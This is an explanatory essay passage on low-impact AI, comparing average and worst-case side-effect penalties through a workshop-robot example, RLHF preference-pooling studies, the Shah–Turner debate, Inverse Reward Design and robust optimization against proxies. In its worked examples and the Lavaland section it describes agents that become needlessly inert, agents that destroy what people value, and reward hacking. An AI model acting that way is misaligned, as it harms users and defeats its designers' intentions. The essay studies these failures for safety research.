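A defender of the average can reply that some goals should be sacrificed. Over a thousand workshops, binning instead of boxing earns 100 more units of task reward and adds 18 units of expected loss. If λ = 1 is the right exchange rate, a designer who insists on boxing gives up 100 units of reward to avoid 18 units of expected loss. The economist John Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities also supports binning.

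This reply is sound when low probability is the only cause, even if the designer is unsure of the probability. A designer who is 90% sure that P is 0.02, but thinks it might be 0.2, can use the weighted average, 0.038. That is well below 0.11, so the robot should still choose binning.

The reply is much weaker when the errors tend to go in one direction, as they often do for rare, high-stakes goals. A small sample usually contains no example of a rare goal, and a 0-to-1 scale removes the high stakes that would have justified protecting it. Experience corrects these errors slowly. Even if none of the last 150 users wanted a specimen, the true probability that a user wants one could still be as high as 2%.

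Boxing the specimen when nobody needs it wastes only 0.1 of task reward, but the loss from binning it when someone does need it grows with the stakes and has no fixed limit. When the careful plan gives up this little reward, a designer who distrusts the numbers has good reason to choose it. This is still an argument from expected loss, and it works only for goals the designer has thought of.

Someone could accept every number and still reject the conclusion, because the average treats a 2% chance of a total loss as no worse than a certain loss of 0.02. People buy insurance to avoid that sort of gamble. The delayed-specification argument excludes such risk aversion by assumption, with no reason given against it.

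### Language models trained on pooled preferences

The nearest large-scale evidence comes from language models, but it concerns reward learning (inferring what people want) and doesn't test side-effect penalties. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it.

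Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that this procedure implicitly averages. With enough data, the fitted preference between two responses is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. To measure the effect, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. The table gives the share of each group's comparisons that a single reward model predicted correctly.

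| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so at 10:1 the model did worse than chance on the minority. Most of the drop in accuracy had already happened at 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the users, so a goal doesn't have to be rare for a pooled model to get it wrong.

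The language models trained on these rewards showed the same pattern. After training on the 10:1 data, the model's responses beat those of the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues then fitted a separate reward model for each group and trained the language model to raise the lower of the two scores. The win rates rose to 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority. The minority's improvement is large, but the test had only 50 prompts and GPT-4 also acted as the judge, so the majority's small gain may be noise.

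In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also separated the groups during reward learning. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Their controlled setting had no noise, so the results show that pooling can lower accuracy and widen the gap even when nobody makes mistakes in their comparisons.

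The smallest group isn't always the worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment with minorities of 1% and 10% where the majority had a negative average score and the minority had a positive one. The scores came from two different reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so we can tell which group is worse off only if the two scales are comparable. The same is true of penalties.

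### Averaging votes or averaging values

Pooled comparisons don't record how much a response matters to each person. Someone who slightly prefers a response and someone whose future depends on it may each contribute one vote. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists this among the basic limits of the method. These results therefore can't be used to judge expected loss.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 20, showing it is worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But 80% of users'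 comparisons between responses would go against it, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements have the same distribution for every response. The two can differ when one response matters enormously to a few people, and in general no method can recover the average utility from pairwise comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

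Their remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each response, which reveals disagreement that a single score hides. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the content of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method thus detected that the ratings followed different standards without being told which standard each rater had used.

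Pooling can even miss the best average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. In the paper's model, β measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 5, this means every method delivers at most about 40% of the best average for some population. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its original version, as developers usually require.

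These are bounds for the least favourable populations and don't measure what happens to typical users. Haghtalab returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and Bao in a 2026 conference paper with the milder subtitle *RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites that paper and studies guarantees for separate groups.

Particular people can lose out even when the average is decent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how total welfare changes when a developer gives slightly more weight to one source of training data. At the standard RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across sources, whereas with weights that maximised total welfare, the effect would be zero for each source. The standard solution can therefore give some people's comparisons too little weight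 and others' too much, even if the only aim is to maximise total welfare.

There is also a technical argument for averaging over groups. Comparisons show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level, so many reward functions fit the same data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives the same best policy whichever of these reward functions is used. As in the doll example, adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, but it can change which policy is best for the worst-off group.

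## Why does guarding against the worst case leave an agent nearly inert?

Penalising the largest loss to any conceivable goal leaves an agent nearly inert because one conceivable goal is for the agent to leave no trace at all, and almost every useful plan defeats that goal. A designer could still choose this penalty to avoid sacrificing rare goals. It requires no probabilities, and the designer can't leave out anyone's goal by mistake.

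### The largest loss over all goals

Suppose first that nobody can change the outcome once the agent has finished. Let P(x) be the probability of outcome x if the agent follows its plan, and Q(x) the probability of x if the agent does nothing. A goal is any function f that gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1. Its loss is its expected score under inaction minus its expected score under the plan:

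L_f = Σ f(x) · (Q(x) − P(x)),

counted as zero if the sum is negative.

To find the largest loss, imagine an opponent who picks f after seeing the plan. Wherever inaction makes an outcome more likely, Q(x) − P(x) is positive, and the opponent sets f(x) = 1 to count all of it. Everywhere else the opponent sets f(x) = 0. In other words, the opponent picks a goal that pays for whatever inaction would have produced. The largest loss is then

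Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), summed over the outcomes where Q(x) > P(x).

This sum is the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) presents as a way to compare probability distributions. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves the same equality in the same two steps.

For example, suppose a robot may open an office window, and the outcome is what happens to the papers on a desk. The probabilities are invented.

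| Outcome | Do nothing | Open the window | Difference | Score under the worst goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers stay in place | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 1 |
| Papers shift | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Papers fall on the floor | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0 |

The penalty is sensible so far, with a largest loss of 0.40 for someone who wants the papers to stay where they are.

*A game of quantum advantage* (2020) explains that the distance also measures how easily an observer could tell that the agent had acted. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot opens the window, and someone who sees only the papers has to guess whether it did. The best strategy is to guess "did nothing" if the papers are in place and "opened the window" otherwise, which is right 70% of the time. For a distance d, the best success rate is (1 + d)/2.

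Now suppose the description of an outcome also includes whether the window is open. The window is always closed if the robot does nothing and always open if the robot acts, so no outcome can occur under both plans. The distance rises to 1, and the worst-affected goal is keeping the window closed, even if nobody minds an open window. Adding detail to the description of an outcome can raise the distance but never lower it, because the opponent can always ignore the new detail.

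### Why no plan beats doing nothing

Doing nothing is the reference outcome, so its penalty is zero. Tong and colleagues chose their baseline partly for this reason.

Acting can't be free if it achieves anything. Suppose the task reward is also a function r of the outcome, with values between 0 and 1. Then 1 − r is a possible goal too: it belongs to someone who wants the task to fail. A plan that raises the expected task reward by G lowers the expected score of this opposite goal by G, so the worst-case loss is at least G. The plan's advantage over doing nothing is therefore at most

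G − λG = (1 − λ)G.

If the penalty weight λ is above 1, every plan that helps with the task has a negative score, so the best option is to do nothing, however careful the alternatives are. Besides the task itself, the argument needs only the opposite goal, so a much shorter list of goals that includes this opposite has the same effect.

Acting only some of the time doesn't help the agent. If it follows a plan with probability q and otherwise does nothing, the extra reward and the worst-case loss both shrink in proportion to q, so a plan that is worse than doing nothing remains worse however rarely the agent follows it.

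### Changes that people can undo

The derivation above uses the outcome the agent leaves behind to calculate the loss for each goal. If loss instead means a fall in attainable value, the result is milder because people can still act afterwards.

Suppose the agent has moved the environment away from the reference state, but someone can reliably bring it back in k steps. That person can return to the reference state and then pursue any goal as well as before. At worst, they earn nothing on the way. On the 0-to-1 scale, this gives

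V_g(current) ≥ γ^k · V_g(reference),

so no goal can lose more than 1 − γ^k. This is the limit from the appendix to the SafeLife paper, which also covers gains and so uses the longer of the journeys there and back. For losses, only the journey back matters.

| Steps needed to undo the change | Largest possible loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.99 |
| Impossible to undo | 1 |

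A five-step delay therefore causes very little loss for even the worst-affected goal. But the limit on that loss depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the same delay could cause a loss of 0.41.

Turner and colleagues use this result to explain why their penalty restricts an agent less than a penalty on every changed cell. An agent can push crates around and put them back later while losing little attainable value, but the cruder penalty penalizes every crate that is out of place. The explanation applies to the worst case as well as the average, because the limit holds for every goal.

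Worst-case loss doesn't distinguish trivial irreversible changes from serious ones. If a robot permanently scratches a table leg, the achievable value of the goal of having an unscratched table leg falls from 1 to 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 1, the same as for burning down the building. Most actions leave some permanent trace. For example, the robot uses electricity, its wheels wear down, and a passer-by remembers seeing it. Whether these traces count depends on how much detail the designer includes in the description of a state. A coarse description makes the worst-case measure usable, but the measure then ignores any change the description omits.

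### The workshop robot under the worst case

In the workshop, the person who wants to find every object where it was has the same effect on the worst-case loss as someone who wants the task to fail. Binning and boxing both have a worst-case loss of 1, as before, so binning scores 1 − λ and boxing scores 0.9 − λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything | Robot's choice |
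|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bin |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Bin |
| 1.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 0 | −5.00 | −5.10 | Do nothing |

With the worst case, the robot bins everything when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the two options tie. The robot never boxes, even though boxing is the only option that clears the room and keeps the specimen. With the average, it boxed when λ was between about 5.6 and 8.0.

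A designer who finds that the robot won't move will probably lower λ, but as soon as the robot moves, it throws away the specimen just as it would without a penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned of this kind of jump. A designer might start with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, then behave dangerously at the next one. Sometimes there may be no weight that makes the AI both useful and safe, because even a modest action can have a large impact. If people can see that the AI has done something, the news may spread and influence economic policy or the future development of AI.

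An averaged penalty can leave the agent more freedom to act. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues normally raised the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more conservative, but it stopped moving entirely only at higher values.

The workshop robot can also act under a worst-case penalty if its changes are easy to reverse. Suppose it can photograph the room before boxing everything, which lowers the task reward to 0.85 but lets the next user restore the old layout in five steps. With γ = 0.99, the loss to the person who wants that layout is at most 0.049. The largest losses are now 0.1 each, for the paints and the specimen, so this plan scores 0.85 − 0.1λ. That is higher than the score for binning once λ is above about 0.17, and higher than the score for doing nothing until λ reaches 8.5.

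But that works only because the table lists four goals. If every conceivable goal counts, someone may want their unfinished work never to have been photographed. Once a photograph exists, no later action can achieve that goal, so the worst-case loss is 1 again.

### Saturated penalties

A *saturated penalty*, which writers on low-impact AI describe as "maxed out", is at its maximum for nearly every action. Taking the maximum over all goals is one way to saturate a penalty, and counting everything that an action influences is another. Every action has a tiny physical influence on almost everything that happens later, so a penalty that counts influences without measuring their size gives all actions the same score.

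When all active plans have the same penalty, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. The agent's behaviour then depends on the penalty for inaction. If inaction has no penalty, the agent does nothing unless some plan earns more task reward than the penalty subtracts, in which case it picks the plan with the highest task reward. If inaction also gets the maximum penalty, the agent picks that plan at every value of λ, just as it would without a penalty.

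Armstrong and Levinstein had to deal with the second possibility because their reference outcome is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. A world with an idle AI still differs from that one. If worlds are described in full detail, each one either contains the running AI or doesn't, so no world can occur in both cases. One of the two remedies they suggest is to seal the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is on. The other is to group together all worlds that agree on a very large number of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

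With this grouping, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest penalising the largest change in the probability of any single group of worlds, whereas the total variation distance adds up the changes. Suppose the AI's actions move all the probability from a million equally likely groups to a million different ones. The total variation distance is 1, but no single group's probability has changed by more than one in a million. The penalty avoids saturation here, but it misses a complete change in the world if the new probability is spread thinly. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the number and variety of the measurements, hoping that with millions or billions of them, an AI couldn't gain great power without disrupting some.

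Chaotic environments also cause saturation. Lindner and colleagues point out that when small disturbances grow quickly, the future after any action looks very different from the future after inaction. An agent changes the weather just by moving around, which usually doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane also changes the weather. If the penalty is the same for both, the designer faces the same choice as in the workshop. The agent may cause serious harm if λ is small, and it doesn't act if λ is larger.

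Lindner and colleagues think the problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving, have these effects. If only unusual actions have them, such as firing a weapon, a strong penalty hardly interferes with normal work. They also expect the problem to grow as agents get better at predicting. An agent that can't foresee how its footsteps will affect next year's weather assigns nearly the same probabilities to that weather whether it walks or stands still, so the distance between the two predictions is small. A better model of the atmosphere would increase that distance and raise the penalty for walking.

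A penalty could therefore work in training but saturate later, when the agent's model of the world improves. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, since it has to foresee side effects to avoid them. Describing the world more coarsely may not be enough either, because a chaotic system can amplify a small disturbance until it shows up even in a coarse description.

### Shah's objection to a penalty over all goals

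The best-known argument about whether such a penalty leaves an agent able to do anything concerns a sum over goals rather than a maximum. Alexander Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed an early version of attainable utility preservation that considered every *computable* utility function, meaning every rule a computer could follow to score a history of actions and observations between 0 and 1. The penalty was a weighted sum of the changes in attainable value for these functions, whether up or down.

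Turner divided this sum by the effect of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, multiplied by a budget that the designer chooses. Since the agent's own utility can't exceed 1 and inaction has no penalty, the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Turner also argued that any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it can achieve some other goal. A commenter found Turner's proof unclear and gave a simpler one, which uses a goal that scores 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did nothing. Swapping the 1 and the 0 gives the opponent's goal from the start of this section.

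The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that it wasn't clear whether such an agent could do anything useful. Turner had published criteria for a good impact measure, such as working with any task and not depending on human values. Shah noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 for every action would meet all of them except the requirement that the measure be a "natural kind", resting on a clear and universal concept. Because the maximum utility is 1, this penalty guarantees that the agent does nothing.

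Shah's general claim was that three properties are hard to combine:

- *objectivity*, meaning that the measure doesn't depend on human values
- *safety*, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan
- *usefulness*, meaning that the agent can still do some useful things

Two details of the proposal made the tension worse. Turner had suggested a penalty of 1.01 for any action expected to increase the reference action's effect, to stop the agent from inflating it. Shah thought this could rule out about half of all actions, and Turner called that a great point. Turner had also suggested measuring 50 similar reference actions and using the smallest nonzero effect, but Shah objected that this would make an inert agent much more likely.

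Turner replied that the list does exclude the constant penalty, because it fails the natural-kind criterion, and was considering adding a criterion for usefulness. The work had so far concentrated on preventing bad outcomes, and Turner expected that relaxing the penalty wouldn't be too hard. Turner also said that it was premature to conclude that no useful measure existed after only two months of work by one person, and that nobody had yet named a goal that the agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way.

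Turner's most substantial reply was that the agent would avoid actions people disapprove of, without the designer having to specify what people value. If people switch the agent off, it can no longer achieve most goals, so any action that changes the chance of a shutdown incurs a penalty. Turner admitted not knowing whether this would also make the agent too restricted.

Shah welcomed the approval mechanism but thought it covered only part of what people want. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the agent couldn't stop it, even if it knew that people wanted it to. Relying more on approval would also make the proposal less independent of human values. Shah's intuition was that a constant penalty is arguably more natural than one on changes in both directions. He agreed that he hadn't proved the three properties incompatible, but said that anyone designing an impact measure should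 prioritize showing why the claim doesn't apply to their measure.

Neither side established its conclusion in the exchange. Turner's post contains cases in which the agent provably does nothing, such as when it is certain that people will shut it down whatever it does. But whether the weighted sum generally makes an agent inert depends on the weights, the reference action and the budget, and nobody could calculate the sum over all computable functions to find out.

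### What carries over to a maximum

One of Turner's examples shows how much the combining rule matters. An agent must get a square of floor painted. It can do that by knocking over a bucket, or it can enter a closet through a one-way door, which doesn't help with the task. Turner gives equal weight to four goals: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. The reference action has an effect of 0.5 and the budget is 1, so each penalty is divided by 0.5.

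| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change over the four goals | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Score with the average | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Largest change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the maximum | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An agent penalized for the average loss across goals paints, because painting ruins only the goal of an unpainted floor, which has a quarter of the weight, while entering the closet ruins two goals. If the penalty uses the maximum loss instead, the agent does nothing. A designer could make it act again by changing the divisor, but under the maximum, painting would still not count as a smaller change than getting stuck in the closet, whatever the divisor.

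Shah's doubts about usefulness therefore apply more strongly to a maximum. Inertness was a plausible worry for a weighted sum over all computable goals, but the calculation with the opposite goal proves it for a maximum over all goals judged by outcomes whenever λ is above 1. The constant penalty is also no longer just a thought experiment, because with λ = 1.01 the maximum gives a penalty of exactly 1.01 to every plan that is certain to leave a trace inaction wouldn't have left.

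Turner's replies help less here. The natural-kind criterion doesn't exclude the maximum, because the total variation distance is a clear and widely used concept. *A game of quantum advantage* calls it one of the most natural measures of how well one can distinguish two distributions. Approval doesn't help either, because even if people welcome a painted floor, the goal of an unpainted floor still loses everything, and the maximum counts that loss in full.

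Shah also worried that an agent would never help people if it had to leave their abilities unchanged. Penalising only losses addresses this worry when the list of goals is short. But it changes nothing when the list includes every possible goal and goals are judged by outcomes, because every goal f then has an opposite, 1 − f, that loses whatever f gains. For example, curing a patient counts as a total loss for the goal that the patient stay ill.

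The conflict between objectivity, safety and usefulness carries over, but the points about the size of the reference action and the agent's shutdown don't, because they depend on how Turner built that particular penalty. The maximum over all goals is objective whether λ is above or below 1. With λ above 1, it is as safe as doing nothing, but useless. With λ below 1, it may permit useful work, but once it is saturated it also permits the most destructive way of doing that work.

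### Krakovna on measures that ignore human values

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability and future tasks, later sided with Shah on the central point. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and *value-agnostic*, or independent of what people care about. She mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they might care a great deal if it is some special kind, and the agent can't tell which case it is in without knowing something about their preferences.

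Krakovna has also warned that randomly chosen goals would mostly reward details such as the exact positions of air molecules. Such goals would outweigh the ones people have in an average over states, and a single one is enough to saturate a penalty that takes the maximum. Turner disagreed that the warning applied to the 2018 proposal, which scores the agent's observations rather than the state of the world.

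Krakovna doesn't think the loss of value-agnosticism matters much. A designer can include information about human preferences in the features used to describe the world, or in the weights on the options the agent should preserve. But if the designer has to learn people's preferences anyway, this may be no easier than teaching the agent everything people value. Krakovna is unsure whether it would be easier, but suggests that a separate low-impact term might at least make the agent's reward function easier to interpret.

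A designer who uses the worst case has fewer ways to include this information about which goals matter. Giving the air-molecule goals a tiny probability nearly removes them from an average but doesn't change the maximum. The designer can instead describe the world too coarsely to express these goals, limit their possible losses, exclude them from the set, or judge the agent by something other than loss, such as regret.

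## Can the worst case be limited to goals someone might plausibly have?

A designer who removes implausible goals can still penalize the maximum loss over the remaining goals and get useful work from the agent. However, the penalty does not protect a real goal that was left off the list.

### Choosing the goals by hand

Suppose the workshop's designer removes the goal of finding every object exactly where it was, having decided that nobody who shares a room can expect that. The largest remaining loss is 1 for binning, because of the specimen, and 0.1 for boxing. Binning scores 1 − λ and boxing scores 0.9 − 0.1λ.

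| Penalty weight λ | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.895 | Bin |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Box |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Box |
| 8 | 0 | −7.00 | 0.10 | Box |
| 10 | 0 | −9.00 | −0.10 | Do nothing |

The robot now boxes for any λ between about 0.11 and 9, an 81-fold range, so the designer can misjudge λ badly and still get the careful plan. With the average loss, removing the same goal left only a fivefold range.

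If the designer also forgets to list the specimen, the largest loss is 0.1 for both plans, and the robot bins everything at any λ below 10. The specimen's owner, who was fully protected while on the list, then has no protection.

A probability cut-off would not have produced the right list. The old layout has a probability of 0.08 and the specimen only 0.02, so a cut-off at 0.05 keeps the layout and drops the specimen. Both plans then have a loss of 1 again, and the robot either bins everything or does nothing. The designer instead removed the layout goal because no useful plan can satisfy it. That rule is risky too, since it would also remove the goal of someone who has an experiment still running on the bench and wants the room left alone.

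Several researchers have instead tried to infer which goals are plausible from the reward function a designer wrote, the agent's observations of the world, or the way people ordinarily behave.

### Inferring the goals from a stated reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants. The designer, Alice, writes a *proxy reward* with a particular training environment in mind. The method assumes that the better a proxy's resulting behaviour in that environment scores on her true reward function, the more likely she is to write that proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function. If two of them lead to the same behaviour in training, Alice's proxy can't be used to distinguish them, even if they differ completely on something the training environment didn't contain.

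The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. One approximation is to compute how the robot would behave in training under her actual proxy and treat that behaviour as an expert demonstration. The more skilled the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards, the more of these imaginary demonstrations it counts.

Maximising expected reward over the resulting distribution of reward functions gives the same plan as maximising their mean, so the plan doesn't depend on how much the functions disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of reward functions and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

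They tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which she never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot's path crossed lava, in four versions of the problem:

- *Side effects:* the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but nothing in training shows how much weight the lava indicator should have.
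- *Reward hacking:* two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but on lava one reads "grass" and the other reads "target".
- *Raw observations:* the robot sees only 50 numbers for each square, with no indicator for lava. The proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and a linear regression on 1,000 examples turns the 50 numbers into a reward.
- *Classifier:* the observations and terrain rewards are the same, but a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target.

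The robot that planned for the worst plausible reward function crossed lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. It did about as well with raw observations as in the two simpler versions, even though nobody had given it a concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for both robots, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

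### The minimum at each step or over a whole path

The robot can look for the worst reward function in two ways. It can choose one for the whole path, or a new one at every step:

- *whole path:* maximise the smallest value of Σ r(s_t) among the sampled reward functions r
- *each step:* maximise Σ (the smallest r(s_t) among the sampled reward functions)

The second rule is more cautious because the imagined opponent can switch reward functions along the way. Suppose a path crosses one purple tile and one orange tile, and the robot has two plausible reward functions.

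| | Purple tile | Orange tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function A | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| Reward function B | +4 | −10 | −6 |
| Lower value at each step | −10 | −10 | −20 |

A detour scores −8 under both reward functions. If the robot takes one minimum over the whole path, it crosses the tiles, because the worst score for crossing is −6. If it takes a minimum at each step, crossing totals −20, so it takes the detour, even though neither reward function scores crossing that low. The stepwise rule in effect adds the goal of someone who hates both tiles, so it can bring back some of the caution that shortening the list removed.

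In Lavaland, the stepwise rule was substantially more robust than the whole-path rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they worked with a limited sample of reward functions. To avoid several kinds of dangerous terrain, the stepwise rule needs the sample to include a function that penalises each kind, but these can be different functions. The whole-path rule needs a single function that penalises all of them, and a small sample may not contain one.

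### Why reward functions need a common zero

As in the doll example, adding constants to the reward functions can change which option is best in the worst case. Suppose going left is worth 2 more than going right under one reward function and 1 less under another.

| Zero point | Worst value of left | Worst value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going right counts as 0 | −1 | 0 | Right |
| Going left counts as 0 | 0 | −2 | Left |

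The option that defines the zero wins a worst-case comparison unless the alternative is better under every reward function. The zero in a robot's features is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to choose a meaningful one before taking the minimum over reward functions. Loss already has a meaningful zero because it is measured from the reference outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points. The first is the initial state, which tends to make the robot stay where it is when the reward functions conflict strongly. They consider this desirable, but it also means the agent can become inert again when much of the environment is new. The second is the average of the features the robot would have encountered in training. The third adjusts each reward function for the total reward available on the map. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps usually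 also had a path similar to those in training. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

### What keeps the Lavaland robot moving

In the previous section, a single possible goal of making the task fail was enough to stop the agent from acting. Inverse Reward Design makes that goal very unlikely. If Alice wanted the robot to stay away from the target, a proxy that sends it there would be a terrible choice, so a sample of reward functions will rarely include one that rewards staying away.

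The same reasoning could identify the right set of goals in the workshop. Suppose Alice tested her robot by asking it to clear rooms that contained benches and paints but no specimens. Since she asked for this, she probably doesn't object to all clearing. But the tests give no evidence about specimens, so the robot has to allow for the possibility that they matter. That leaves the three goals that lead it to choose boxing. However, the method infers only what Alice wants, and the next user may still want the old layout.

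The protection depends on the true reward function, or something close to it, being among the possibilities. Lavaland's reward functions are linear, meaning they add up weighted features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of the three would express what Alice wants. They also assume that her mistakes are random rather than systematic. The robot also avoids all unfamiliar things, good or bad, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. As a remedy, they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions.

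### Reward functions that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the plausible set as every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy, measured over the situations that an existing *reference policy* visits. The agent then maximises its return under the worst function in the set.

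This worst case has a simple formula. Let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's, with 0 meaning no difference. The guaranteed gain in true reward is

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

Suppose r = 0.6 and G = 1. The smallest possible χ² is then 1, which guarantees a gain of 0.6. If the agent has to change its behaviour more to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² = 2, the guarantee falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Copying the reference policy guarantees 0, so an agent maximising the guarantee would do that instead.

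The agent therefore falls back on the reference policy in cases where a side-effect penalty would make it do nothing. This prevents inertness if the reference policy does something useful. The guarantee also requires that r is correct and that the agent stays within situations the reference policy visits. Outside those situations, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be.

Liu and colleagues compared their agents with an earlier method that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. They used five test environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. Their agents had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case figures exclude runs that entered situations the reference policy never visits, which the researchers report separately. They tried several values of r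 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

To make the agent less cautious, Liu and colleagues tried a smaller set of rewards, made up only of weighted sums of known features. The agent trained on it did best when the true reward used those features. But the true reward may also depend on features the proxy omits, such as the political cost of restrictions in the pandemic test. When the worst-case reward could use features missing from training, this agent's performance fell, while that of the agent trained on the larger set barely changed. The smaller set has the same weakness as the short list in the workshop.

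### Keeping the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, choose the set by probability. Their agent considers many *world-models*, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It ranks the models by their probability given what it has seen so far, then adds them to the set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. The agent follows the policy whose lowest expected return among these models is highest. Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95% pessimistic when β = 0.95.

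Applying this rule directly to the workshop's goals would not save the specimen.

| Share β | Goals kept | Largest loss, bin | Largest loss, box | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Bench | 0 | 0 | Bin |
| 0.85 | Bench, paints | 0.1 | 0.1 | Bin if λ < 10 |
| 0.95 | Bench, paints, old layout | 1 | 1 | Bin if λ < 1 |
| 0.99 | All four | 1 | 1 | Bin if λ < 1 |

The specimen goal is the least likely, so it joins the list last, after the layout goal has already made the two plans look equally bad. Therefore, no value of β leads the robot to box.

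Cohen and Hutter's agent improves on this static version because it learns and can hand over control to a *mentor*, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero for everything it could do.

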